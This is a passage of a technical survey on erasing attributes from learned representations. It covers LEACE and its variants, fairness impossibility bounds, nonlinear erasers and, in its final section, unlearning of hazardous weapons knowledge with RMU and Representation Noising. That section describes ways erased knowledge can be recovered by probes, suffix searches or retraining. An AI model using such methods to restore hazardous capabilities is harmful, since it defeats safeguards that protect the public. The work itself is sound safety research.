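He and colleagues tested LEACE, an eraser that equalises the two groups' average representations while changing the vectors as little as possible. They also built a version, TC-LEACE, that equalises the averages within each diagnosis. It finds one direction that separates patients with a tube from those without among people who have a collapsed lung, and a second direction that does the same among people who don't. It then removes both directions. The owner needs tube and diagnosis labels to fit TC-LEACE, but can then apply it to new images without labels.

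The table gives AUROCs on the X-rays for RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on chest X-rays. The attackers and the diagnostic models were linear models and small neural networks. The first two rows use whichever attacker did better on validation data.

| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
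| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker still reaches 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, even though LEACE passes two common checks. A linear probe for the tube scores exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as LEACE guarantees, and the attacker who doesn't know the diagnosis stays below the ceiling of 0.886.

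Most of this leakage is nonlinear, so LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover it. The conflict between overall and within-label erasure concerns the much smaller linear part. Some of that part is sampling error, because the owner fits the eraser on one set of patients and releases vectors from another. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the released vectors, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. TC-LEACE reduced these scores to 0.502 and 0.483.

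TC-LEACE mainly improves diagnosis compared with LEACE. It recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that linear models lost under LEACE, with almost the same conditional leakage. It deliberately keeps the association between diagnosis and tube, so an attacker who doesn't know the diagnosis can detect the tube more accurately than under LEACE. Neither method prevents a neural network from detecting the tube.

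A third method, which other researchers had proposed for medical images, made tubes easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. It subtracts the average difference between patients with and without a tube. Much of that difference comes from the diagnosis, so within a diagnosis, the subtraction itself marks the patients who had a tube. A neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes within diagnoses was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with no erasure, depending on the encoder.

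These results come from one pair of labels in one hospital, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. He and colleagues therefore also tested 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face images, with four encoders. In one pair, the task was to detect smiling and the concept was high cheekbones. After LEACE, the average AUROC among images with the same task label was between 0.860 and 0.900, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained.

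Again, most of this was nonlinear. With the CLIP encoder, a linear attacker who knew the task label reached only 0.579 on average, and 0.619 for the third of pairs with the strongest association. In that third, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of LEACE's linear accuracy loss on comparisons between people in different concept groups. Over all 85 pairs, its advantage on this measure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Most pairs were only weakly associated, so LEACE had lost little accuracy on them.

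### The minimum error that equal groups force

β is also the difference between the groups' *base rates*, the shares of people with Y = 1. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, show how this difference limits accuracy. Let b₀ and b₁ be the base rates, and let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of each group for which a predictor answers yes.

1. Within a group, the error rate is at least the difference between the share of true positives in the population and the share of yes answers. The two groups' error rates are therefore at least |b₀ − p₀| and |b₁ − p₁|.
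2. By the triangle inequality, |b₀ − b₁| ≤ |b₀ − p₀| + |p₀ − p₁| + |p₁ − b₁|.
3. Rearranging gives error₀ + error₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁| − |p₀ − p₁|.

The last term is the prediction gap. If the IPM is at most ε and V contains the predictor, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least |β| − ε. In the hospital example, ε is 0 and β is 0.6, so the minimum is 0.6. Diagnosing a collapsed lung whenever Z = 1 reaches this minimum, with error rates of 40% for tube patients and 20% for the others. For the New Zealand X-rays, perfect overall erasure would force an error rate of at least 38% in one of the groups. Overall accuracy could hide this, because only 7% of the images show a tube.

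Zhao and Gordon tested the inequality on the Adult census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned more than $50,000. They trained an income classifier with an adversarial discriminator and varied the weight on erasure.

| Weight on erasure | Prediction gap | Sum of error rates | Minimum sum for that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
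| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

A weight of 5 cut the gap by 83% and added only 0.020 to the sum of the error rates, because the classifier was already making more errors than the theorem requires. Raising the weight to 50 added another 0.065 and barely reduced the gap further. The inequality gives only a minimum for the sum of the error rates, and a poorly trained classifier can far exceed it.

The inequality does not apply when the requirement is equal error rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect predictor meets this requirement whatever the base rates.

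### A bound measured on one population

A change of population can undo erasure completely. In the hospital example, suppose every patient a clinic sees with a tube has Z = 1 and every patient it sees without one has Z = 0. The encoder is unchanged and its IPM was zero at the hospital, but at the clinic Z always reveals whether a patient has a tube.

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that such a population exists for any yes-or-no predictor that doesn't give everyone the same answer. Some person in one group must get a yes and some person in the other must get a no. In a population made up of these two types in equal numbers, the prediction gap is 1. So only an encoder that gives everyone the same vector can guarantee a small gap for every population.

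The proof assumes that each record belongs to a fixed group and that the new population can be any distribution over the records. It therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every population, but not one limited to populations similar to the original.

Lechner and colleagues argue that real populations do change. In their example, a data owner has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a local bank branch has 80 loan applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. Group sizes alone do not affect the bound, but the bound can fail if the branch's applicants differ from other members of their own group, for instance because the branch offers only large loans.

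Another of their theorems holds even if the population stays the same. If the groups' base rates differ for at least one of two tasks, no representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks and also guarantee equalized odds for every predictor on both. A representation that allows perfect predictions contains both labels, so a vendor can use either label to predict the other. Equalized odds in both directions then generally requires each of the four combinations of labels to have the same frequency in every group, which would make the base rates equal.

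The theorem needs an exception for tasks that are opposites, such as predicting who will repay a loan and who will default. Releasing only the repayment label allows perfect predictions for both tasks, and every predictor based on that label satisfies equalized odds, whatever the base rates. The theorem also requires perfect accuracy, so it does not rule out approximate guarantees.

### What conditioning and re-measuring can repair

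Shen and colleagues present their work as a complement to these results, showing what is possible when the population does not change. If the total variation distance between the concept's groups is small and the representation Z predicts the task label almost perfectly, then the equalized-odds gap and several other measures of unfairness are small, even if the owner never saw the task labels. This is because Z nearly determines the label, so groups that match overall must nearly match within each label too. However, Zhao and Gordon's inequality implies that both conditions can hold only if the base rates are close.

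When the population changes, the owner can extend a bound by also bounding how far each group's distribution moves. An IPM obeys the triangle inequality, so the new IPM is at most the old one plus the distances that the two groups' distributions have moved. If the IPM was 0.05 and each group moves by at most 0.03, the new IPM is at most 0.11. The owner has to justify the 0.03 separately.

Conditioning on the task label helps in the earlier case of a disease that becomes more common in one group, provided that the sick and the healthy people in that group each look the same as before. The IPMs within each label then stay the same, because they don't depend on how many people are sick. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) shows that a fixed predictor's equalized-odds gap also stays the same. Its ordinary prediction gap can grow by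 at most the sum, over the groups, of the change in each group's base rate times the difference between that group's true and false positive rates.

For example, suppose a predictor flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people as sick in both groups. If 20% of each group is sick, it flags 24% of each group. If the disease then spreads to 40% of one group, the predictor flags 38% of that group. The prediction gap rises from 0 to 0.14, which equals the limit of 0.2 · (0.8 − 0.1), but the equalized-odds gap stays at zero.

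Parikh and colleagues observed the same pattern when they changed base rates in an experiment. For methods that matched the groups overall, the prediction gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. For methods that matched them within each label, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, but the prediction gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32. Matching within each label therefore protects equal error rates but not equal rates of positive predictions. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves more generally that some fairness criteria still hold after this kind of change, while others can fail even though the classifier stays the same.

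Luo and colleagues note that their guarantee allows for changes in the labels, because it doesn't depend on any assumption about them. That is correct if only the labels change, for example because a vendor chooses a new task. In the disease example, the spread of the disease also changes the mix of records within a group, and Luo and colleagues leave changes in the records to future work.

Real population changes rarely fit one assumption exactly. Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on about 1.6 million US census records, using income classifiers trained on data from 2014 or from a single state. Between 2014 and 2018, the bound for changing base rates overestimated the change in the prediction gap but had the right order of magnitude. Between states, the mix of workers differed more than the base rates did, and a bound for changes in that mix was useful only for some classifier thresholds.

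*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) calculates the worst unfairness of a given classifier over all populations within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the data, without specifying the kind of change. But the user still has to choose that distance, and the result covers one classifier rather than every predictor a vendor might build.

The most direct repair is for the owner to keep the encoder, collect a new sample from the vendor's population, and recalculate the IPM or a certificate such as FARE's. This requires no assumption about how the population changed, but it requires people's group membership, which the vendor may not have or may not be allowed to collect. It also comes too late to prevent harm if the vendor is already using the representations, and if the result is bad, the owner has to train a new encoder.

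## Erasing attributes from language-model representations

The owners in the earlier experiments mostly trained their own small encoders. Retraining a large language model for every concept takes too much computation, so owners usually keep the model frozen and apply a second function, an *eraser*, to the vectors it computes. The eraser acts as the last part of the encoder, so the earlier bounds apply to its output.

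### Linear erasers

*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects every vector onto the directions that the classifier does not use. It repeats these steps on the projected vectors until new classifiers do no better than chance. Each round removes another direction, along with any other information encoded there.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* summarises R-LACE, which turns the same task into a game. One player chooses a linear predictor of the concept, and the other chooses a linear transformation of limited rank that makes prediction as hard as possible. Both methods guard only against linear predictors. They still depend on training, but the best linear classifier is much easier to find than the best neural network.

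LEACE, the eraser from the chest X-ray tests, replaces training with a formula. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when all the concept's groups have the same average representation. For two groups the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the averages are equal. Take any linear score θ · z + b and any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within a group is at least the loss at that group's average score.
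2. The average score is the same in both groups, so giving everyone that one score does at least as well. No linear predictor beats the best constant guess.
3. Now suppose the averages differ. Start from the best constant guess and move θ slightly in the direction of the covariance between Z and S. That covariance is not zero, so the cross-entropy falls, and some linear predictor beats the constant.

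If V consists of the functions θ · z with θ of length at most 1, the IPM is the distance between the two average vectors, so it is zero exactly when the averages are equal.

Let μ be the overall average, δ the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ the covariance matrix of Z, which we assume is invertible. For a two-valued concept, LEACE is

r(z) = z − δ · ( δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) ) / ( δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ).

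The fraction is a linear estimate of the concept from z, and the eraser subtracts that multiple of δ. With more groups the formula becomes

r(z) = z − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ),

where P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled vectors Σ^(−1/2)(z − μ) vary with the concept. For two groups there is at most one such direction, as He and colleagues point out. Of all the affine erasers that achieve linear guardedness, LEACE changes the vectors least on average. In one comparison by Belrose and colleagues, INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17.

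For example, suppose a model represents each biography by two numbers, and that each gender falls equally often on two points.

| | Before erasure | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Women | (4, 3) or (−2, −3) | (3, 3) or (−3, −3) |
| Men | (0, 1) or (−2, −1) | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) |

LEACE moved every point by a distance of 1, which changed the averages from (1, 0) for women and (−1, 0) for men to (0, 0) for both. Setting each point's first number to zero would also have made the averages equal, but the average squared change would have been 6 instead of 1.

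A linear probe trained with cross-entropy on the erased vectors will give everyone a 50% probability of being a woman. But the product of the two numbers is 9 for women and 1 for men, so a nonlinear probe can identify everyone's gender.

Even a linear rule can do better than chance here. The rule "woman if the first number is above 2" is right for half of the women and all of the men, a balanced accuracy of 75%. Linear guardedness allows this because it concerns the average loss, not the number of correct guesses. Accuracy can be higher still. If 90% of women have Z = 1, the other 10% have Z = −9, and all men have Z = 0, both groups average 0, but a threshold at 0.5 reaches 95%. He and colleagues make the same point about AUROC, which would be 0.9 in this case. The sigmoid IPM is also 0.9, so an owner who measured it would notice the problem.

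SPLINCE, one of several variants of LEACE, keeps linear guardedness and also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label. EleutherAI, which published LEACE, also offers a version that uses each record's true concept label during erasure, but warns that it can make the concept easier for nonlinear predictors to recover. For example, suppose Z is 1 for 60% of women and 40% of men, and 0 for everyone else. The label-based version shifts each group so that its average becomes 0.5. Women then have values of −0.1 or 0.9, and men have 0.1 or 1.1. The best balanced accuracy in predicting gender from Z therefore rises from 60% to 100%.

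### Kernel and rate-distortion erasers

An owner could fix the two-number example by adding the product of the numbers as a third coordinate and applying a linear eraser to all three. Kernel erasers do this with many features at once by replacing z with a long feature vector φ(z), whose inner products give the kernel, and applying a linear eraser to φ(z). Kernelized Concept Erasure (KCE) uses R-LACE as the linear eraser, and kSAL uses a different one.

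This guards against predictors that are weighted sums of the chosen features. Belrose and colleagues note that the protection does not carry over to other kernels, and they conjecture that nonlinear erasure in general is intractable. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, add that these methods can fail even with the original kernel, because a predictor can apply a further nonlinear function to the erased features. Equal averages would rule out recovering the concept this way only under extra conditions, such as roughly Gaussian features.

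*Rate-distortion* erasers rearrange the vectors instead. The method KRaM, which Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, introduced, builds on a formula for the number of bits per vector needed to store n vectors of dimension d with a small error ε:

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det( I + (d/nε²) · ZZᵀ ).

Here Z is the matrix whose rows are the n vectors. R(Z) is large when they point in many different directions. A second version, R(Z | K), multiplies each entry of ZZᵀ by 1 if the two records have the same concept value and by 0 if they don't. KRaM trains a network to maximise

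R(Z | K) − λ · | R(Z) − b |,

where b is the value of R for the original vectors. The first term pushes apart people with the same concept value, so that the groups mix. The second keeps the total volume roughly constant. Without it, the whole space could expand while a curved boundary still separated the groups. If the volume collapsed, the vectors would lose most of their other information. For a concept such as age, the owner can replace the ones and zeros with graded similarities.

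No theorem limits what a predictor can recover after KRaM. For a two-valued concept, the objective does not exclude linear recovery, because multiplying every man's vector by −1 changes neither R(Z) nor R(Z | K). If the vectors for women and men all lie close to the same point away from the origin, the concept is almost gone. After the sign change, a linear classifier separates the two groups perfectly, but the objective's value is the same. Training may rarely end in such an arrangement, but confirming that requires a separate test.

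### HSIC, a measure of dependence

Several newer erasers minimise the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of Z and S and the product of their separate distributions. Randomly reassigning the concept values across the pairs (Z, S) gives pairs that follow the product distribution. If Z and S are independent, the reassigned pairs have the same distribution as the real ones, so HSIC is zero.

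The kernel for pairs multiplies a similarity k between representations by a similarity l between concept values. If (Z, S), (Z′, S′) and (Z″, S″) are three independent draws, then

HSIC = E[k(Z, Z′) l(S, S′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] · E[l(S, S′)] − 2 E[k(Z, Z′) l(S, S″)].

For a two-valued concept this reduces to the MMD between the groups. Let l be 1 for equal concept values and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of people in group 1. Then

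HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² · MMD².

With groups of equal size, HSIC is one eighth of the squared MMD. In the earlier three-value example the MMD was 0.39, so HSIC is about 0.019.

A small positive HSIC, like a small MMD, limits only the functions in the kernel's space. With a Gaussian kernel, an HSIC of exactly zero means Z and S are independent, so no predictor can recover the concept. An encoder can lower HSIC just by shrinking its output, so the two erasers below that use HSIC rescale every vector to a fixed length and set the kernel's width from the typical distance between vectors.

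### Obliviator and the cost of erasure

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, works in rounds of two steps. The first step trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping the HSIC with the original vectors high. If the owner has task labels, the encoder also keeps the HSIC with those high. The second step finds functions of the encoder's output that vary most with the information to be kept but have zero covariance with the concept. Their values become the input to the next round. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without these rounds, the accuracy of gender classifiers levelled off above chance.

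Training lowers only an estimate of HSIC, computed from a sample with an approximate kernel. Akbari and colleagues therefore tried to recover the removed attribute with three neural networks and seven kernel classifiers, and reported the highest accuracy that any of them reached. After a single-step erasure, the neural networks performed at chance, while one kernel classifier reached about 80%. The networks did about as well as that classifier once a second procedure had reduced the number of dimensions, so their earlier failure had come from training difficulties, as with the discriminators that Elazar and Goldberg tested.

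The experiments used three datasets. Bias in Bios contains short biographies labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. DIAL-MENTION and DIAL-SENTIMENT contain Twitter messages in African-American or Standard American English, with dialect as a stand-in for race. The task in DIAL-MENTION is to predict whether a message mentions another user, and in DIAL-SENTIMENT whether it is happy or sad. On vectors from BERT fine-tuned for the task, attackers could still predict the erased attribute after the best earlier method, with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points higher than always guessing the larger group. Obliviator reduced their accuracy to close to that baseline.

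Akbari and colleagues also measured how much erasure reduced task accuracy at each stage. In one experiment with a different text encoder, they varied how strongly dialect was associated with sentiment. The table gives the accuracy of sentiment predictions as Obliviator lowered the attackers' accuracy in predicting race.

| Attackers' accuracy on race | 50% of happy messages in African-American English | 60% | 70% | 80% |
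|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, almost complete erasure lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one percentage point. With the strongest association, it lowered accuracy by more than 14 points, mostly in the last two stages. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the dependence. But a larger sample with the same skew would not prevent the loss. If happy and sad messages are equally common, the base rates in the 80% column differ by 0.6, as in the hospital example, so matching the groups overall must either remove information about sentiment or leave information about dialect among messages with the same sentiment.

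The last part of the erasure also took the most computation. On BERT vectors of the biographies, Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower the attackers' accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 70%. Lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds, two thirds of the total.

### MANCE

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, edit each vector in small steps and keep it close to vectors that the language model produces for ordinary inputs. They reason that these vectors occupy only a small, structured part of the space, and that moving a vector out of it damages other information.

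1. Train a neural probe for the concept and find the direction in which each vector would change the probe's output fastest.
2. Find the nearest unedited vectors and the directions in which they vary most. Keep only the part of the first direction that lies along these.
3. Reduce the vector's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.
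4. Repeat, training a new probe every eight rounds.

A version called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and then removes two directions in which the groups differ most in spread. In the two-number example, women's erased vectors lie three times as far from the centre as men's, so this second step would remove the remaining signal.

Avitan and colleagues erased sycophancy, gender and safety from the vectors of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They allowed each eraser to lower accuracy on one other attribute, such as profession when erasing gender, by at most three percentage points. After LEACE, a new neural probe's accuracy was still 18.6 points above the majority baseline on average. After MANCE++, the average was 0.0 points above the baseline across the 37 of 39 settings in which the method stayed within the limit. A version that could move vectors in any direction left the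 probe 9.8 points above the baseline and stayed within the limit in only 30 settings.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic. For each setting, Avitan and colleagues report the round whose leakage on the test data was closest to zero. An accuracy measured on 2,400 test examples has a standard error of about one point, so with many rounds to choose from, some can land near zero by chance. The probes that guide and evaluate the erasure are both small neural networks, and another kind of attacker might recover more. The comparison with Obliviator is unclear, because one table in the paper shows it within the limit in 13 settings and another in all 39.

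Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements with a fixed kind of probe, not as guarantees. Even the linear guarantee from LEACE may not hold after the later edits, because they can move the groups' averages apart again.

### An autoencoder with a theorem

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham prove what an ideal nonlinear eraser would preserve. Their encoder turns the language model's vector X into a code Z, and a decoder rebuilds X from Z together with the concept S. Training minimises

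reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(Z, S).

This resembles the method of Madras and colleagues, but there is no discriminator to train.

The theorem assumes that X depends only on S and on some remaining content U, that different combinations of the two always give different vectors, and that U is independent of S. If Z is independent of S and the decoder rebuilds X perfectly, then Z contains as much information about X as any function of X that is independent of S. Write H for entropy, the uncertainty in a variable measured in bits, and H(X | S) for the uncertainty in X that remains once S is known. The proof has four steps:

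1. Z is a function of X, so the information it contains about X is its whole entropy, H(Z). This is also the information it contains about X and S together.
2. Z contains no information about S, so all of H(Z) is information about X that someone who already knows S would gain. That quantity is H(X | S) − H(X | Z, S).
3. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero. What remains is H(X | S), which no code independent of S can exceed.
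4. Once S is known, X and U determine each other. Since U is independent of S, H(X | S) = H(U).

For example, if U takes eight equally likely values and the two genders are equally common, X carries four bits and the ideal code keeps the three that come from U.

Simai and colleagues call a code with both properties perfectly nonlinearly guarded. The theorem assumes that Z and S are independent, and that assumption alone protects against predictors. The theorem then proves that an owner who achieves independence and perfect reconstruction has lost nothing else.

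The assumption that U is independent of S often fails. In biographies, profession is associated with gender, so a code that kept everything about profession would reveal something about gender. Simai and colleagues also state that the theorem describes ideal conditions and does not show that training reaches them. The training problem is not convex, and the owner can only estimate HSIC from a finite sample.

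They therefore tested the trained codes with three kinds of probe besides the neural network used for their main results. The table compares these probes' accuracy on the concept with the accuracy of always guessing the larger group.

| | Bias in Bios (gender) | DIAL-MENTION (race) | DIAL-SENTIMENT (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the larger group | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
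| Kernel classifier | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On the original biography vectors, a gender probe was right at least 99.4% of the time, so the erasure removed most of what these probes could use. By the earlier formula, the best probes in the three columns still have prediction gaps of at least 0.07, 0.14 and 0.03, so the erasure was not complete. The nearest-neighbour result for DIAL-SENTIMENT is below the baseline, but its balanced accuracy could still be above 50%.

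A direct test of independence also found traces of race. Simai and colleagues computed HSIC on held-out messages and compared it with values obtained after shuffling the race labels. They repeated the test on 20 separate subsamples, with a threshold that would reject independence by chance about one time in 20.

| Messages per subsample | DIAL-MENTION, rejections | DIAL-SENTIMENT, rejections |
|---|---|---|
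| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

For the original BERT vectors, every test rejected independence, even with 1,000 messages. After erasure, HSIC was at least 84 times smaller on DIAL-MENTION and 67 times smaller on DIAL-SENTIMENT. The remaining dependence is weak, but it shows that the codes do not meet the theorem's condition.

The autoencoder kept more task information than Obliviator. The next table shows profession accuracy on Bias in Bios after both methods had lowered gender accuracy to about the same level. Obliviator's higher figures generally come from the version that uses profession labels during erasure, and the autoencoder does not need those labels.

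| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession, no erasure | Profession, Obliviator | Profession, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 80.5% | 56–61% | 74% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | 57% | 84.8% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA, 1 billion parameters | 63% | 83.4% | 66–74% | 81% |

Simai and colleagues trained each method from five random starts and reported the run with the best trade-off, so a typical run would probably look worse for both.

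### Erasing a concept inside a running model

All these methods change vectors after the language model has computed them and leave the model itself unchanged. Belrose and colleagues also erased information about each word's part of speech while the model was running, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*.

Erasing at one layer is not enough, because the next layer is nonlinear. In the two-number example, a layer that multiplies the numbers would produce 9 for women and 1 for men, which a linear probe can read. Concept scrubbing therefore fits a separate LEACE eraser at each layer:

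1. Collect the vectors at the first layer for a sample of text, and fit an eraser to them.
2. Apply the eraser, and pass the erased vectors to the next layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to that layer's output, and continue to the last layer.

Each eraser thus sees the vectors that the model produces when all earlier layers have already been erased.

Belrose and colleagues measured the damage by the model's loss in predicting text, in bits per byte. For the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73. Over four letters of English, that is equivalent to going from about 7 equally likely continuations to about 120. Erasing random directions instead left the loss at 0.69.

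The random control shows that removing these particular directions caused the damage. The model probably uses part of speech to predict the next word, but the same directions may also carry other information that varies with part of speech. The loss alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also does not show that part of speech was gone, since a nonlinear probe might still have found it at any layer.

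Nonlinear erasers are harder to use in a running model. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may not have the same number of dimensions as the original vector, so it cannot simply replace that vector. An autoencoder's decoder does return a vector of the right size, but small reconstruction errors can accumulate as the model generates text. Simai and colleagues replaced the final-layer vectors of Qwen2.5-7B with decoded ones to make its text less toxic. They measured text quality by perplexity, which is higher when the unmodified model assigns the text a lower probability. Perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding the vectors without changing the concept caused similar damage, so reconstruction was the problem. An autoencoder whose code had four times as many dimensions, trained on vectors from more positions in the text, lowered the perplexity to 10.9.

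For their main toxicity results, they instead took the difference between the vector's decoded non-toxic and toxic versions and added it to the original vector. At moderate strength, this lowered the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074 and raised perplexity only to 3.81. But the original vector is still part of the sum, so this changes what the model writes without guaranteeing that the concept is gone from its representations.

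Other ways of steering the text can hide a concept without removing any information. Simai and colleagues tested one that applies an invertible linear map to match the averages and covariances of the vectors for toxic and non-toxic text. A new probe recovered toxicity from the changed vectors with 71.3% accuracy. After they reversed the map, a new probe reached 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for untouched vectors.

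## How hazardous knowledge is erased from a language model's activations

The erasers described so far hide an attribute of the input, such as gender, and leave the language model's weights unchanged. Developers who erase hazardous knowledge instead want to remove a capability, such as answering questions about weapons correctly, and usually retrain part of the model to do it. Most methods push the model's activations or outputs on hazardous text towards a target. An IPM limits only how well predictors can distinguish the two distributions it compares, so what any bound means depends on that target.

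### Steering activations to a fixed vector

Most of these experiments use the question set introduced by Li, Pan and colleagues in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing gives 25%. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668. The questions cover knowledge related to dangerous material, such as earlier steps in the same research, because publishing the dangerous material itself would help attackers. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

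Their erasure method is *Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU). "Unlearning" is the usual name for removing something from a trained model. RMU draws one random vector u of length 1 at the start and keeps it fixed. It then retrains the model to minimise

average over hazardous tokens of ‖Z_new − c · u‖² + α · average over ordinary tokens of ‖Z_new − Z_old‖².

Z_old and Z_new are a token's activations at a chosen layer before and after retraining. The constant c sets the length of the target, and α sets the weight on preserving ordinary activations. Retraining changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. The hazardous text comes from biology papers and GitHub documents, and the ordinary text comes from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues also collected ordinary text from biology and computing, but found RMU worked better with text unlike the material to be erased.

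RMU moves the activations on hazardous text to a single point, usually much further from the origin than ordinary activations. This makes hazardous text easier to tell apart from ordinary text, but it removes the differences between one hazardous text and another. If every hazardous token had exactly the activation c · u, later layers would receive the same vector whatever the question was, and could not choose the right answer.

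A close but inexact fit to c · u gives a weaker guarantee than an exact one. If the activations on questions with each of the four answers lie on average within r of c · u, the Wasserstein distance between the activations for answer A and those for answer B is at most 2r, because each distribution can be moved to c · u by shifting its activations an average of at most r. The average outputs of a predictor with slope at most L then differ by at most 2rL between the two groups. But a later layer or a probe can have a large slope, which makes this bound loose, and anyone with the weights can retrain the earlier layers, which often brings the knowledge back.

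Li and colleagues used RMU on hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. They did not use it on chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general ability, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
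| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Zephyr-7B still scored at least 43.8% on biology after each of three earlier unlearning methods, which lowered its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points. RMU has remained a standard comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) used it as the only other method in tests on two larger models.

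The overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but scores in virology and computer security, which are close to the targeted knowledge, fell sharply. Scores in college biology and computer science held up. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues against RMU's practice of disturbing all features of an activation alike, since hazardous and ordinary knowledge share some of them.

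Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by training linear probes on half of the questions to pick the right answer from the activations. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. This is modest evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a probe on Zephyr-7B had at most about 2,100 training questions for vectors of 4,096 dimensions, and it could find only linear traces. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for a prompt suffix that would make Yi-34B answer. The search succeeded on the original model within 50 steps. After RMU, 2,500 steps yielded only gibberish, though this test used one question from each subject. Li and colleagues caution that changing three layers may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

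*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector u in RMU's target with one associated with truthfulness. RMU still erased hazardous knowledge, and the models also did better on a test of whether they avoid common falsehoods.

Other changes to the target affect what a perfect fit would remove. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, whose target has a length proportional to that of the original activation. After a perfect fit, the new length would still determine the old one. Another variant, RSV, uses the original activation plus a random vector as its target. A perfect fit to this target would remove no information. If the vector is the same for every token, subtracting it restores the original activation. If training draws a new vector each time, the squared loss is lowest at the average target, which is the original activation.

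### Representation Noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, address a developer who releases a model's weights and wants to stop attackers from retraining it to give harmful answers. Before release, the developer trains the model to minimise

stability loss + α · noise loss − β · ascent loss.

The *stability loss* is the usual next-token prediction loss on harmless answers. The *ascent loss* is the same loss on harmful answers, and training raises it because of its minus sign. The *noise loss* is the distance between activations on harmful text and random vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian, N(0, I). Rosati and colleagues measure this distance by MMD with Gaussian kernels, so the noise loss is an IPM.

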